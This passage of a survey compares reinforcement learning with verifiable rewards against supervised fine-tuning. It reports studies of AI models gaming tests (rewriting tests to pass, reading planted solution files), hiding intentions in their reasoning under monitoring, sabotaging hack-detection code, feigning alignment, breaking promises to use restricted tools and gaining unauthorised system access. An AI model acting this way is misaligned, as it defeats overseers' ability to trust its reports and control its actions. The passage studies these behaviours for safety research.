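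The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Accepting them only on one side of the right answer halved the range of accepted errors, but final accuracy was lower than when the checker accepted them on both sides.

### Why some false positives stay harmless

Faulty tests do not always lead to worse models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems, with rewards based on one of two sets of tests. One set was the benchmark's original tests, about three per problem, and the other was about a hundred extra tests per problem. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps per run.

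The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and Zhang's analysis rules out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Two other small models gave similar results, though larger models or longer training might not.

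One likely reason is that these mistakes had little in common. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this idea with a very small network that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the checker's overall error rate.

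Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the probability that the network gave to accepted answers. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When a single wrong answer was accepted for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, and true accuracy was 84%, compared with 97% in the first case. The 16% average depends heavily on one bad run, but with a higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs.

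This happens because all the problems share the same weights. When the check for one problem accepts a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely on every problem, and when a check rejects it, training makes it less likely on every problem. The effect did not appear in a network with separate parameters for each problem. A bug in one sorting program earns reward on one task and usually fails on others, whereas a blank page can earn reward on every request for a web app.

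It is better to fix the checker errors that let the same wrong answer pass on many tasks. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 points.

### Whether imitation avoids the problem

SFT doesn't use the checker during training, so it doesn't push the model to exploit the checker's gaps. A model trained this way learns to write blank pages only if its data contain them. But developers often use a checker to choose the data, and any hack that passes the check then becomes a training example.

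Khalifa and colleagues studied such outputs with a number puzzle. The model receives a file containing several numbers, a target and a space for an arithmetic expression that reaches the target. A second file contains the test. The model can pass the test by solving the puzzle, but it can also change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the test so that it always returns `True`.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with GRPO, rewarding outputs that passed the test. Two learned to hack, while the other six improved at the puzzle. The researchers then gave those six a round of SFT before the same reinforcement learning. The demonstrations were 15,599 outputs from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the test. About 1.2% of them were hacks, which o4-mini had used when it could not find a solution.

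After SFT, the models still hacked at a rate near zero. During reinforcement learning, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time. Some smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct apparently also learned its method of hacking from the demonstrations, since it rewrote the test, while a model that had learned to hack without SFT changed the target.

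A control experiment used demonstrations without hacks to separate the effect of the hacks from that of SFT itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then almost never hacked during the same reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. In other experiments with 2,000 demonstrations, raising the share of hacks from 5% to 10% or 20% made hacking begin earlier.

SFT alone therefore did little harm here, because a model that copies its data faithfully produces hacks about as rarely as they appear in the data. The damage came from the reinforcement learning that followed, which rewarded the hack after SFT had made it likely enough to appear among the model's samples.

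### How often current models hack

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured hacking in five models available in August 2026. It used 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which a model works at the command line, and added a folder named `admin` containing the reference solution and the tests. A program recorded whether the model accessed these files, so the measurement did not depend on anyone's judgment of the model's behaviour.

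Each model attempted the tasks with no warning and with four increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which it used the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
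| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The first column is the hardest to interpret. Roth and colleagues write that a note in the folder tells the model not to explore it, but the note they print only describes the files. If the model wasn't warned, it could have opened them as part of routine exploration. In one such case, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

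The general warning in the second column is closer to ordinary use, since a developer rarely knows in advance which shortcut a model will find. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose, but the increase could be chance because each figure is based on fewer than 90 attempts. In one attempt, that model's reasoning addressed whether copying the solution would count as an exploit and described it as legitimate problem-solving.

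All these rates are lower bounds, because the monitor detects only use of the planted files. Models hacked more on harder tasks, as the factor $1-s$ would predict if training had shaped the habit. However, the benchmark tests finished models, so it cannot show which stage of training caused the behaviour.

Other benchmarks give very different rates. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, four of these models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, they hacked at most 2%. A model's hacking rate is therefore meaningful only for the kind of opportunity to hack that the benchmark provides.

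### Protecting the question and the tests

The simplest repair is to keep the model from changing what the checker examines. Developers can make the test files read-only, or compare the files before and after each attempt, much as Ma and colleagues compare specifications in their audit. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such protections cut agents' exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering their success on the tasks. These protections don't prevent blank pages, which a model can produce without changing the question or the tests.

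Withholding some of the tests makes it harder for the model to hard-code the expected results, because it cannot copy values it has not seen. This works only if the model cannot access the withheld tests. The planted files in Roth and colleagues' benchmark simulate a leak of such tests. Withheld tests can also be weak, and any wrong program that passes them is rewarded.

For puzzles like those of Helff and colleagues, a checker can test the answer again on a logically equivalent version of the puzzle, where a rule still works but a list of labels does not. Gupta and Joshi report that this second test nearly eliminated the gap between reward and true performance.

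### Scoring a hack below an honest failure

If a program can detect a hack, the reward can penalise it, but a small penalty can leave the hack with a positive advantage. In the example with eight outputs, suppose the trivial output gets a reward of 0.25 instead of 1. Its advantage falls from 1.73 to 0.28 but stays positive because most honest attempts get 0. If it gets −1, its advantage is −2, and training makes the model less likely to produce it.

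A small penalty for a trivial output has no effect when every genuine attempt fails. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the trivial output's advantage is 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0.25. Only a reward below that of a failed genuine attempt makes its advantage negative. Ma and colleagues' reward for verified programs follows this rule.

Khalifa and colleagues used milder penalties, under which a hack still received a reward of between 0.25 and 0.75. The penalties brought hacking below 20% while the model continued to improve at the puzzle, probably because it often solved the puzzle without hacking. Telling the model not to change the tests also reduced hacking but hurt its real performance, and the stricter wording reduced its success rate to zero.

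A penalty works only on hacks that the detector recognises, so training with one favours hacks that escape detection. Khalifa and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which the model o3-mini, under stronger pressure, began to write reasoning that hid its intentions while it continued to hack.

### Adding a different kind of check

A second check helps most when it fails on different outputs from the first. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the language model could assess whether an app did what the user wanted, which the compiler could not do. Two language models are more likely to fail on the same outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges made such similar errors that together they were about as useful as two independent judges.

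*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows how much a judge can miss without a mechanical check. Fetanat compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with two versions trained by GRPO, one rewarded by tests and the other by a language-model judge. In an earlier run, fewer than 1% of the trained models' answers were invalid Python. When Fetanat generated new answers from the released models, 63% and 67% were invalid, usually because of an extra closing bracket.

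The judge's scores barely reflected this. The last three columns of the table show the share of 421 problems on which at least one of 128 answers succeeded.

| Model | Answers that parse (%) | Judge approves (%) | Judge approves and code parses (%) | Passes tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 99.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 44.2 |
| Trained on tests | 37.0 | 95.3 | 66.3 | 30.2 |
| Trained on the judge | 33.1 | 96.4 | 66.5 | 28.3 |

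The judge's score is high partly because the judge has to approve only one of 128 attempts. But the judge also accepted 61% of the invalid answers from the model trained on its verdicts. A Python parser takes very little compute and catches all of these. It cannot detect valid programs that do the wrong thing, so the judge's score remains far above the test results even when the code must parse. The test results are too low, though, because some prompts omitted the function name that the tests required.

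This is not clear evidence of reward hacking. The model trained on tests produced almost as much invalid code, even though invalid code never passed a test. Fetanat could not find the cause, and a fault in storing or loading the trained models would also explain the results.

Developers can also train the judge to resist known hacks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that did this with phrases known to fool a judge. The training prevented all the collapses that had occurred before, but a new search found other phrases that fooled the improved judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

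### Measuring with a stricter check

A rising reward doesn't show whether a model is hacking, because hacks raise the reward too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training can leave the true success rate undetermined. Measuring that rate requires outside information, such as human judgments of a sample of outputs or a stricter check not used in training. Zhang's extra tests provided this information for the version trained on the original tests.

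Such a check can also find weak tests before training begins. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* proposes fuzzing, a related method that feeds a checker many deliberately faulty outputs to see which it accepts.

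Sampling from an untrained model can miss hacks that become common only during training, so developers need to repeat the measurement as the model changes. They could also use the stricter check for some of the training. Egashira and colleagues found that using an exact checker at one step in ten was enough to restore progress where it had stalled, but they needed it at every second step where accuracy had collapsed. In most cases the models kept using the trigger, because it still earned reward at the other steps and no longer prevented them from giving correct answers.

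## What each method changes besides the trained skill

Training for one skill changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Even a model that never exploits its checker can lose older abilities, write its reasoning differently, or behave differently in situations that training never covered. A better checker would prevent some of these side effects, but others could occur even with a perfect checker. Training on reference examples (SFT) has its own side effects.

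### Forgetting older skills

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how much existing ability models lose while learning a new skill. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. Models usually learn less and forget less with gentler training, so they trained dozens of models under different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty.

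GRPO raised accuracy on the new task and hardly changed scores on older skills. For the language models, these scores came from six general benchmarks, including HumanEval. SFT also raised accuracy on the new task, but it substantially lowered scores on older skills. The losses were steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop in the older scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, which gives the paper its name, is that on-policy training tends to find a solution close to the original model. They measure closeness on prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$, as the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$:

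$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\, \|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

A developer can compute this during training without any data from the older tasks.

Two models that always pass the check can differ greatly in how far they are from the original model. In the earlier example, the valid outputs A, B and C had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Discarding the invalid output D and rescaling the rest gives 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. This distribution has a divergence of 0.11 from the original, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution that always passes is closer. A model that always writes the reference, C, also always passes, but its divergence is 2.30.

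There is also a proof that an idealised policy-gradient method converges to the closest solution. The proof assumes that the set of possible models is convex, which is not true of neural networks, and real updates can miss that solution. In the example, an expected-reward step made C slightly less likely, although the closest solution makes it more likely. Still, a model that ended up writing only A would have a divergence of 0.69, far below 2.30.

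These figures, like the theorem, measure the divergence with the trained model first, while the formula puts it second. The formula's version would be infinite for any model that never writes D. Because the theorem uses the other direction, it doesn't directly explain why the formula predicts forgetting, though in practice the two versions predicted it about equally well.

To test the prediction, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a very small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone to tell even from odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

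Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test whether SFT itself causes forgetting. They calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs and used them for SFT. The network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. When they instead used SFT to train on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning, the results matched that network's. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the training data, not from the use of a reward.

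A checker helps preserve older skills by selecting correct answers from the model's own samples, which are close to the original model by construction. Learning from wrong answers doesn't explain why GRPO forgets less than SFT. On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved older skills about as well as GRPO. Lowering the probability of wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

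### Instruction following without loss in mathematics

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast in *Soft-SVeRL*, where the reward relies on a language model's judgment. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions with explicit constraints, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Another language model turned each of 56,339 prompts into a checklist. A judge model then decided which items the response satisfied, and the reward was the share of items it met.

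Training with a 20-billion-parameter judge raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, from 73.9% to 84.2%. The training data contained no mathematics, but the score on MATH-500 also rose, from 87.6% to 89.6%. SFT on a larger model's outputs lowered the MATH-500 score to 83.6%. With 500 problems, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the two-point gain could be chance. The six-point gap between the methods is less likely to be chance.

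Training with exact rules instead of the judge left the MATH-500 score almost unchanged, at 87.8%. It is safer to conclude that reinforcement learning did not harm mathematics performance than that it improved it. As with MEM1, the SFT examples came from another model, which may explain part of the gap.

Dash and colleagues found a more damaging side effect when the model judged its own responses with the same weights that wrote them. Training could raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, and the model moved towards approving everything. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Adding labelled examples of judging and a penalty for approving failed responses prevented the collapse, and the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. This side effect comes from the choice of reward, since training the model can't make a compiler or a frozen judge more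 lenient.

### Whether people can still read the reasoning

Developers look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that models write before they answer. A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether that reasoning is clear or gibberish.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study what this freedom permits. They define a model's *language drift* as the KL divergence between the texts people write, $P^{(HL)}$, and the texts the model writes:

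$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)\, \|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

Each text here includes both the reasoning and the answer. The proofs assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has a probability above zero under the human distribution, the SFT data and the model.

The first theorem is about reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. From any starting model, some sequences of models drift past any chosen limit without their reward ever falling. The second theorem is about SFT on examples that include reasoning. There, drift has a finite upper limit as long as the loss never rises.

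That limit exists because SFT penalises a model for giving a very low probability to anything in the data distribution. But the limit can be far too loose to keep text readable. Suppose the loss on a prompt starts at 2 and a particular text makes up one in a thousand of the examples. The loss alone then guarantees only that the text's probability is at least $e^{-2000}$, which is effectively zero.

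Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the first theorem describes what the reward permits, not what an actual training algorithm does.

Another weakness of their definition is that it gives a high drift score to a model that stops writing some of the things people write, even if everything it does write is clear. For example, a model that solved every problem in the same plain English would get a high score.

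This matters most for their third theorem, that any limit on drift also limits the achievable reward. A model with the highest possible reward never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so its drift is infinite even if its reasoning is ordinary. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that wrote ordinary human reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using the words with a different meaning. That is possible, but a model could also find a correct argument and explain it clearly, so the theorem doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable must reduce accuracy.

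Some experiments suggest that making a model's reasoning more readable can reduce its performance. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller also cite Jose (2025), in which removing unreadable passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced the models' accuracy.

### Three small models and a reading test

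Sullivan and Koller then compared the two methods on GSM8K, using three small models that had received no post-training. They trained each model five times with SFT on worked solutions and five times with a variant of GRPO. To measure readability, they cut the trained models' solutions short at various points and had three other language models guess the final answer without seeing the question.

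In the table, accuracy before training combines the first and last answers because the untrained models kept generating new questions after answering. The last column compares versions with similar accuracy. A negative number there means that the readers did worse with text from reinforcement learning than with text from SFT.

| Model | Accuracy before training (%) | After SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | Difference in readability |
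|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 32 | 23 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3 | 24 | 12 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 63 | 79 | +0.01 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems it solved afterwards, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. The other two models had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when reinforcement learning has to produce new behaviour instead of strengthening existing behaviour.

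This conclusion depends on one exception among three models, Qwen, which may differ from the others in more than its initial skill. The reading test also measures how early the answer can be guessed. A clear solution whose last calculation comes at the end would score worse than one that gives the result early.

A second test used models from the other runs as readers. The Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning were worse at interpreting one another than those trained with SFT. Each run had apparently changed its model in a different way, so a model trained the same way may not be a reliable monitor.

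These results are compatible with *RL's Razor*. On-policy training may pick the solution nearest to the original model, but even that solution can be far from the model when it can barely do the task. A perfect check on answers would not prevent the drift, which occurs in text that the check does not cover. Lean's kernel likewise does not check any reasoning that a model writes before a proof.

### Traits copied from a teacher

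SFT keeps a model's reasoning close to its examples, which helps only if the examples are good. If the examples come from a model whose language has drifted, the trained model learns the same drift. SFT can also pass on traits that nobody can find in the examples.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained only with SFT: expressing negative emotions, being confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing training examples that showed these traits often worked poorly.

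Date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher model that wrote the examples. Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts where having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. They could not identify which features of the text carried the trait. Reinforcement learning on a checker's verdicts has no teacher to copy traits from, but it can still strengthen traits the model already has.

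Text can also change a model's behaviour without demonstrating the behaviour. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic that trained models on documents discussing whether Claude, the company's model, tends to hack rewards. The models then hacked more or less often depending on the documents, though none contained an example of a hack.

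### Misbehaviour that spreads from hacks

Learning to reward hack on one task can change a model's behaviour well beyond that task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which the company summarised in *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* (2025). They told a model about possible hacks, through additional training documents or in the prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic programming environments where those hacks were possible.

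Around the time the model learned to hack its programming rewards, its behaviour worsened on unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it included reasoning about appearing aligned while hiding other aims in half of its responses. The training had not directly rewarded either behaviour.

The wider misbehaviour also depended on how the training prompt described hacking. When the prompt called hacking acceptable, the model still hacked but misbehaved much less elsewhere. With this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, the model can still exploit the flaw in the reward, but because the prompt permits it, training no longer rewards the model for breaking a rule. Some unwanted generalisation can remain.

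Because Anthropic used its own models and environments, outsiders could not tell how general the result was. *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* repeats the experiments with open models, environments and training software, and finds some of the same effect. The worst individual examples came from models that learned about hacks from the prompt, but some models trained on documents misbehaved more often overall. One of the most misaligned was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model.

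Hacks can spread through imitation too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family fine-tuned on examples of hacks used other kinds of exploits more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to. So the immediate cause is learning to hack, by either method. With reinforcement learning, hacks can also become common without anyone putting them in the data, and closing the gaps in the reward would prevent this.

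Similar problems may already affect models in use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It attributes them to security failures, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A reward that measures only the task could encourage this willingness, but incidents in finished models do not show which part of training produced it.

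### Acting on what the grader rewards

A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. A *reward-seeking* model bases its actions on what it thinks the grader, the process that scores outputs, will reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model might avoid hard-coding a test's results only because it expects the grader to notice. Its output would be correct, but it might hard-code the results once it expected no such check.

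Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers act alike whenever the two want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them in three steps:

1. Train one copy of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite.
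2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how much their behaviour differs.

If behaviour in both copies follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is reward-seeking on those tasks. Stating the preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so later checkpoints were probably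 not just more responsive to the documents in general.

In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and was then given a task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty (%) | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
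| Early in the run | 40 | 24 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before seeing any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards completion changed little. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made the model keep its promise in most cases, even though they also described leaders who wanted the task completed.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained with SFT to satisfy a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. SFT can therefore produce a reward-seeking model too, if its examples favour the grader.

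They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, so gaps in a reward can strengthen reward-seeking. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

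In principle, though, a model could learn to seek reward even if the grader's judgments were always right. A model that followed the grader would then get the same reward as one that followed its developers, so training would not favor the one that followed its developers. A perfect checker would keep hacking from being rewarded but could leave the motive in place. The o3 results don't settle whether this happens, because the training run may have included tasks that the model could hack.

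Not every run of reinforcement learning produces the effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such increase. The two models differ in their earlier training and in their reinforcement learning, so this doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it limits how far one can generalise from it. A negative result is also hard to interpret if the model hasn't learned the documents well, and even in the original study, recall of the documents was low on some tasks.

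*Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* measures how often Olmo 3 mentions that it may be undergoing a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose with SFT, fell sharply after Direct Preference Optimization, and rose again with RLVR. It roughly doubled between two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that differ only in about three additional weeks of RLVR on the same data. This is unusually direct evidence that more reinforcement learning can make a model mention tests more often. But a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour to suit the grader, and the rise during SFT shows that imitation can also make such remarks more common.

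## What examples still supply and how to combine them with a check

Reinforcement learning changes a model only when some of its outputs earn more reward than others, and on hard tasks this may rarely happen. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, all eight outputs in a group fail with probability $0.99^8$, or 0.92, and all outputs in a group of 64 fail with probability 0.53. GRPO makes no update from a group in which every output fails, though the model could have learned from a single reference output.

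*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems where this keeps happening the *dead zone*. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of its hard problems, even with 16 attempts at each. Ouyang and colleagues had the same difficulty with DiffuCoder, where the reward from tests stayed near zero throughout training even though they drew ten samples per problem.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) shows that giving credit for individual steps doesn't solve this. One such method, VinePPO, rates a step by generating several continuations from it and counting how many succeed. If all continuations fail, every step gets the same rating. Another method has a second model write the continuations, but a strong model recovers from bad steps and a weak one fails even after good steps. A check that scores some failed outputs higher than others can help, such as static analysis or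 the graded reward for incomplete proofs.

A low average success rate can also be less of an obstacle to training than it looks. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained models to pick the one correct program out of two to five candidates. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded about 1% of the time before training, yet GRPO with 16 samples per prompt raised the model's average score to 44%. Random guessing would have scored about 32%, so the untrained model must usually have failed to give a usable answer, and learning to give one is much easier than learning to judge programs.

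### What a success costs

As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one. If generating one output takes one unit of compute, an SFT pass over a reference of the same length takes three. A model with success rate $p$ needs $1/p$ samples on average to find a success, so finding one and training on it takes $1/p + 3$ units. That is 5 units at a success rate of 50%. At 1% it is 103 units, about 34 times as much as training on the reference. The difference in time is even larger, because a model generates tokens one after another but can train on all the tokens of a finished text at once.

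Long reasoning adds to the cost. For the 14-billion-parameter model in *Aletheia*, one GRPO step cost $8.56 with a limit of 4,096 tokens per output and $36.99 with a limit of 16,384. The longer limit also raised the average score from 63% to 81%.

The check itself may take little time. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, each rollout took 29.3 seconds with tests and 26.5 with static analysis, so generation accounted for most of the time. Venkatkrishna and colleagues put the running time of a learned code verifier at about 300 milliseconds per sample, while matching an answer against a key takes under one millisecond. Proof search can take much longer, as it did in *JURY-RL*.

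These figures exclude the cost of writing the reference. If an expert needs an hour to write a proof, drawing 100 samples from a small model costs much less. SFT is therefore cheaper mainly when the references already exist or another model can write them.

### Whether rewards add abilities

A policy gradient can reinforce a solution only after the model has written it, so reinforcement learning may make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. When $k$ is large, this share includes problems the model can solve but rarely does.

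In their comparisons, models trained with RLVR beat their base models at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. A base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at $k = 128$ on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, by contrast, beat its base model at every $k$.

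Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, while imitating a stronger model can add new ones. As further evidence, they found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems. They limited the conclusion to the methods of early 2025 and suggested that longer training or interaction with an environment might change it.

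Making existing skills more reliable can produce a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the example of a five-step task in which training raises the success rate of each step from 0.3 to 0.7, which raises the success rate of the whole task from 0.0024 to 0.168. With ten steps, the untrained model would have a 0.15% chance of solving the task at least once in 256 attempts, while the trained model would almost certainly solve it.

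The starting model still needs some chance of getting parts of the task right. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work by Foster and colleagues in which reinforcement learning often requires a starting model that already has some chance of producing good outputs. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves that training on short blocks of a solution before combining them weakens this requirement, because the model then needs a reasonable chance of writing a correct block instead of a correct full solution. In the ten-step example, the model completes a two-step block 9% of the time before training, but the whole task only about six times in a million.

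Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this idea under controlled conditions in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths. Pass@128 never improved on problems of 2 to 10 operations, which the models could already solve. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models solved only occasionally, improved pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations. An output counted as correct only if its intermediate steps were right, so lucky guesses don't explain the gain. The models were tiny and the tasks artificial, but the results show how both sides could be right about the problems they studied.

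### Testing the crossover again

Yang (2026) later found, in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, that much of the original evidence was statistically weak. The study tested nine public models against their base models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. A crossover counted only if there was clear evidence that the trained model led at some smaller $k$ and trailed at some larger one. Only one model met this standard, narrowly, and it failed after correction for multiple comparisons. Many of these tests had little power to detect a small difference, so the crossovers remain possible but unproven.

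The limit on output length matters too. One base model hit an 8,000-token limit in 31% of its outputs, compared with 12% for the trained version. Yang therefore raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell about two points behind their base model at $k = 128$, while two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

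In each of the smaller models, 33 problems accounted for the whole loss. The base model sometimes solved these problems, but the trained model never did in 128 attempts. Training affected even equally hard problems differently. The base model solved two competition problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first 105 times and the second never. On problems it could no longer solve, it usually settled on a single wrong answer. For several of these problems, Yang gave the model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, and it finished correctly only 17% of the time.

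Yang also compared GRPO with SFT from the same starting point, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. GRPO used 8,000 problems, and SFT used the 1,405 of them that had reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems, GRPO with groups of eight raised pass@1 by 23 points and SFT by 12. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 24 more problems than the base model, a difference outside the margin of error. Four GRPO runs solved 10 to 17 fewer than the base model, which is within the margin. SFT also preserved more variety than GRPO. The base model averaged about 18 different answers per problem, the SFT model about 9 and the GRPO models about 4.

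GRPO's advantage on a single attempt was therefore much larger than SFT's advantage at 4,096 attempts, which was less than 1% of the problems. It is also possible to keep most of GRPO's gain while losing less variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version of it side by side to generate text. They used the trained model's preferred token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' preferences differed, and sampled the rest from the base model.

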